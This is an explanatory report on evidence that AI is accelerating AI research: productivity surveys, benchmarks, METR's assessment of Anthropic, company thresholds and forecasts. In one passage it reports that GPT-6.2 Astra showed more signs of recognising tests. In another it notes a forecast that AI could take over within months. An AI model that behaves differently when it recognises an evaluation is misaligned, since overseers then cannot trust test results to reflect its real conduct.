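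The two answers can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish her usual 40 hours of work in 30, and spends the other ten building charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. If the charts are worth a quarter as much as her usual week's work, the value of her output has risen by 25%. Value is therefore a better guide to research progress, but respondents find it harder to estimate.

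METR had several reasons to suspect that even the value estimates were too high:

- Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.
- Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated AI's help before.
- Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could find public work by two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

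Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Repeating the survey could test the forecast, but it would still compare one set of impressions with another.

Anthropic's staff later gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

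Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, the company's research effort might grow by much less. If labour has a weight of one-third in research, as in the earlier calculation, making staff 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by only 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

### Tests and trials

Benchmarks give results that others can reproduce, unlike people's impressions. therandomarchivist describes a benchmark from OpenAI's November system card in which a model had to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cut it by 14.59%. If these second-hand figures are right, training ran 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's.

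Making training faster is a real research task, but the experiments were short and a computer could check the results immediately. As with the growth spurts described earlier, speeding up one easily checked part of the work doesn't speed up a company's whole research by the same factor.

Cost matters as well as skill. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing work, at less than a third of the cost. A company that can run an equally good agent for a third of the price can run three times as many on the same budget. A cheap agent might still be a poor bargain on a long project. Suppose an agent scores 60 with $100 of work and 62 with $1,000, while a person scores 40 and 80. The agent is better at the smaller budget and the person at the larger one. *Metrics of Agent Ability*,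 a July 2026 study by METR's Tom Cunningham, surveys ways of comparing agents as spending changes.

The choice of measure can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. TasteVal is a benchmark of research judgement, meaning the ability to choose experiments worth doing. According to therandomarchivist, performance doubled about every three months on a measure of the compute used for experiments, but only every 14.6 months on a stricter measure of the quality reached with a fixed budget. At those rates, performance would improve about 16-fold in a year on the first measure and less than twofold on the second.

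Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. This doesn't show that its research scores are too high, but it is another reason to compare them with its performance on ordinary work.

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with chance deciding whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness, but it remains good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

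METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but explained in February why the result was hard to use (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered, and it couldn't measure time reliably when developers ran several agents at once. It thought developers were probably faster with AI than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

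Trials will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because doing the comparison tasks without it will take longer and cost more. Even a perfect trial would measure only how quickly developers finish a task, not how much faster the next model arrives.

### Whole research projects

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. therandomarchivist reports that in August OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

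That ratio doesn't show that AI did three-quarters of the research, because an agent's working day may produce much less than a person's. OpenAI also judged for itself whether its system met the definition. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. An intern who needs help can still be very useful, but a researcher has time to supervise only a limited number of them.

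Kirgis and colleagues ran a more demanding test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

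Unpublished questions are a good test because a model can't have read the finished papers during training. The original researchers also knew the problems well enough to notice mistakes that an automatic grader might miss, though they may have preferred their own approach. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate from, and both companies have since released stronger models. The results do show that an agent can complete all the programming in a research project without producing research that experts accept.

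That is a problem for estimates that treat coding as a stand-in for research. It matters less for a company whose researchers choose the questions and judge the answers themselves, since agents that only do the engineering can still save them a lot of time. Finding out how much this speeds up progress requires measuring how quickly the company's models improve.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

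Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

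Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own benchmark index, which has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its previous rate. Three unreleased models made a large difference to that result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal scores make that much harder to argue, but nobody outside Anthropic can test those models.

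Faster progress doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. The acceleration Epoch found in 2024 came with reasoning models, when AI could do little research by itself. METR therefore looked for other causes, and was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

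METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.23. Both figures are far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

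Anthropic's staff told METR that people still did most of the research with AI's assistance, but that there were signs fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, according to METR, AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people.

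The public can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. Even with the full data, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

METR's independence makes its estimate more credible than Anthropic's own. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic supplied the data and turned down a small number of METR's requests for more. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make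 the later change in pace look bigger than it was.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace and, according to thezvi, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. These figures are updates of much the same measurement, so they don't independently confirm one another.

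Epoch's public index shows a weaker acceleration, if any. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. Including November's record of 174 raises this to about 19 points a year, far short of the 30 expected if the rate had doubled. Changes in Epoch's method make small differences unreliable. The index also tracks the best public model from any company, so Anthropic could be accelerating even if the index rises at nearly its old pace.

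Revenue is a broader measure than benchmarks because customers pay for work that benchmarks don't cover. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and a combined growth rate can rise without either company speeding up, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

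When a fast-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth speeds up even if no single company's growth does. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 10 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second. METR avoided this problem by following one company.

METR's doubling also doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. On the calibration described earlier, each ECI point raised research productivity by about 9%, short of the 15% needed. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it warned of a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during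 the work, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion.

### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. By the time its models reach that threshold, the company plans to protect them better against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely. In an August 2026 risk report, it said that its models hadn't reached the threshold.

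METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration under way. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risks from automated research were very low.

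Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it might soon meet the doubling threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it amended the prospectus to declare that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

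Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic could reasonably prepare for a doubling before it was sure that one had happened, so we shouldn't count its declaration as a second measurement alongside METR's.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a rating for "AI Self-Improvement" in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model was rated "High" if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. thezvi quotes the November system card, in which OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High", making it the company's first publicly released model at that level. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. The rating describes how useful a model is for research and does not measure how much faster OpenAI's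 models are improving.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports two measures he announced. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. If a development loop takes six weeks, a 14-day wait makes it a third longer.

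Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the wait. An evaluator inside the company could check both by recording when each model finished training and when researchers first used it to build the next one.

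## How past forecasts fared and what forecasters now expect

Amodei expects that AI may soon be able to build its own successor. People have made similar forecasts for more than seventy years. Several early ones came from founders of AI research, including Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, and most of the predicted dates have passed.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, a computer will fool an average interrogator 30% of the time after five minutes of questions | Met between 2014 and 2025, depending on the test |
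| Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century is "more probable than not" | Missed |
| Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do any work a person can do | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, researchers will have substantially solved the problem of creating AI | Missed |
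| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will probably arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and later | A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Open |

Turing's forecast was off by 14 or 25 years, depending on what counts as success. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy fooled a third of its judges. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter test, in which each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a harder test in mind. Under his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

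### Right about hardware, wrong about what it would bring

Turing's hardware forecast was very good. He expected computers to have about 10⁹ binary digits of storage by 2000, or 125 megabytes, which is roughly the memory of an ordinary home computer that year. He was wrong about how soon people would know what program to run on them.

Moravec made the same kind of error in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He put the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second and expected a supercomputer to reach that by 2010. Supercomputers passed it around 2002, but in 2010 nobody had a program that could make one think like a person. His later forecast, a cheap machine with 100 trillion instructions a second in the 2020s, has also held up fairly well. A graphics card that Nvidia released in 2025 for about $2,000 does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although these are simpler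 than the instructions Moravec had in mind. In 2009 he pushed the date back to 2029 or 2039, but his original date was more accurate.

Kurzweil did worse on hardware. In 1999 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2020. Graphics cards near that price managed roughly 3 × 10¹³, several hundred times fewer. His date for the Turing test nevertheless looks much more plausible now than it did then, partly because companies run their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars rather than on $1,000 computers.

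Simon and Minsky based their forecasts on the early success of their programs, and they may have badly underestimated how much computing the remaining work would take. Moravec later wrote that AI programs had only about 1 MIPS of computing power until 1990, a hundred-millionth of his estimate for the brain. If he was even roughly right, no amount of clever programming could have met Simon's 1985 deadline.

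### What studies of AI predictions found

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each date to a single year. Gaps of fifty years between the dates were common. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases, was that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later.

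Past predictions don't support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. One spreadsheet column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. Several people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

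When Armstrong compared the groups again, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups differ, but the data are sparse and can't show which is more accurate. People who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

The paper's other criticisms don't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts do best when they get quick feedback on their judgments, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets none for twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", steady work of a known kind, from insight. People can forecast grind quite well, as Moore's law shows, but they can't predict when an insight will come. Forecasters who argued that AI will arrive when computers reach the brain's speed assumed that only grind remained,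 often without giving a reason. Some predictions rested only on the forecaster's feelings, and the paper's examples include one by Good and one by Armstrong himself.

In a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in detail. One was the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers had hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in a summer.

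Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and they looked much like those still open. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean the open ones will fail too, because only predictions of fairly early dates could have failed by then. Someone who said "in twenty years" in 2010 may still be about right.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

More recent panels have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), but it happened in July 2025.

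A survey by the AI Digest produced better forecasts. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Outcome |
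|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

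The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 24%. The forecasters were close on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. Accurate predictions of next year's test scores are therefore weak evidence of who is right about when such machines will arrive, since forecasters can agree on the scores but disagree about how much they matter.

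The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has had trouble keeping up with AI progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year, when the best so far was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

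Specialists have been wrong too. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports having expected models' time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tests. They turned out to be about 20 times as long. The same post estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are a half or a third of those on METR's tests, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's 33-fold estimate. The disagreement isn't easy to resolve, because Naam's figure is for 80% success and the two estimates rely on different data.

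People still make overconfident forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general AI by the end of that year, but it didn't. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics.

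McLau was wrong, but the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may have been further off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI made its claim about Navier–Stokes, one of the seven problems, in 2026. If the claim holds up, McLau was about a year too early, while the median expert had given a 40% chance that this wouldn't happen by 2040.

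### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it made dated, numerical predictions. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted speed.

The results varied a lot:

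- The best SWE-bench Verified score had risen from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, while the scenario gave one company a lead of three to nine months.

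The scenario has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's authors also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which моved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% is an average over categories, chosen because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up research. One of the scenario's authors explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that they had mainly lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, so the low grade doesn't mean that AI's help had barely grown. Suppose they first thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast and predicted a rise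 to 1.5. If they later decide that the true rise was from 1.05 to 1.25, the gain is as large as predicted, but the final speed is still below their original estimate of the starting speed.

In August the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and put actual progress at 70–90% of the predicted speed. The grade improved partly because the project dropped older predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been too high. The project also said that one mid-2026 prediction, that China would merge its AI projects under state control, had not come true.

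The result later reversed on the measure that matters most to the *AI 2027* scenario, which is how much AI speeds up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's estimates for Anthropic to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 was 1.9, but that covers only algorithms. If compute still contributes nearly half of all progress and AI doesn't speed that half up, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve about 2.3 times as fast.

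Reality is ahead of the scenario on acceleration, if METR is right, but behind it on several other things. Naam argues that it is far behind on the length of research tasks AI can complete in real work. Both METR and Naam could be right, because many agents doing short tasks well might greatly speed up a company's research.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Members of the AI Futures Project pushed their forecasts later during 2025. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

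In August the group forecast the same milestone in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers. The answers were similar, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Three months later METR's report surprised them all. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with this system would do better relying on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

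The group again used several methods. Extrapolating the recent rate of improvement in research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI does gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, and somewhat later when those runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

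This agreement offers limited reassurance because much of the evidence comes from one company and METR itself was unsure how to interpret it. A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance could mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. One forecast moved by three years after a single report and could easily move again.

Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not by much. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon would come well before the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano had predicted.

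### Current forecasts compared

Three other sources provide longer-range forecasts. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from the public, and its figures here are from July 2026. A small pilot study by METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about acceleration rather than a level of capability.

| Source and date | What is to happen | Condition | Forecast |
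|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes several set tests, mostly of language and reasoning | None | August 2028 |
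| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI: harder tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | Same | Median 2047 |
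| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | Same | 50% by 2116 |
| METR pilot, August 2025 | Two years of progress before 2029 equal the six years from 2018 to 2024 | None | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |

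The pilot's target of "threefold acceleration" is harder to reach than it might sound, because it refers to effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it rose a millionfold in those six years. Matching that in two years would require a thousandfold rise each year, and the last two years that could count are 2027 and 2028. Doubling the old rate, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic on a different measure, would give only a hundredfold rise each year.

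### Different targets and different curves

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected machines that can do every task 69 years before machines that can do every job. A job consists of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. The gap probably reflects what people imagine when they read the question, since "every job" brings to mind surgeons and plumbers. On Metaculus, the forecasts for the two definitions of general AI are four years apart, and one of the definitions requires a robot.

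The institute's median of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability of arrival is about 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039.

The biggest disagreement, though, must come mostly from the growth curves people have in mind, not from their definitions. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while the institute's panel expects AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional, a lower standard, only around 2050. The panel's extra requirements about cost and general agreement might add a few years, and its members answered before METR's report, but neither can explain most of the gap.

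This is easier to see in the panel's forecasts for an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success, because everyone had the same starting point of 1.5 hours and the same target, 2.4 doublings away.

| Forecaster | Median date | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | About 11 months |
| Experts | 2030 | About 21 months |
| Public | 2037 | About 55 months |

METR's original trend, a doubling every 204 days, would reach eight hours in about September 2027, and a doubling every four months would reach it in February 2027. So even the superforecasters were assuming, or at least allowing for, a marked slowdown. Murphy and colleagues found a similar split across all the panel's questions, with about half of the variation in experts' forecasts coming from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

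Forecasters who agree on the shape of the curve can still predict dates years apart. The AI Futures Project's simplest model subtracts 1 from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assumes that the result grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up needed for an automated coder at 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, in line with Anthropic's staff surveys, the date is November 2027. If the doubling time is 5 months but the speed-up in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

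Better measurements would narrow some of the gaps between forecasters. In the METR pilot, superforecasters and experts also gave forecasts on the assumption that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters then raised their chance of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.
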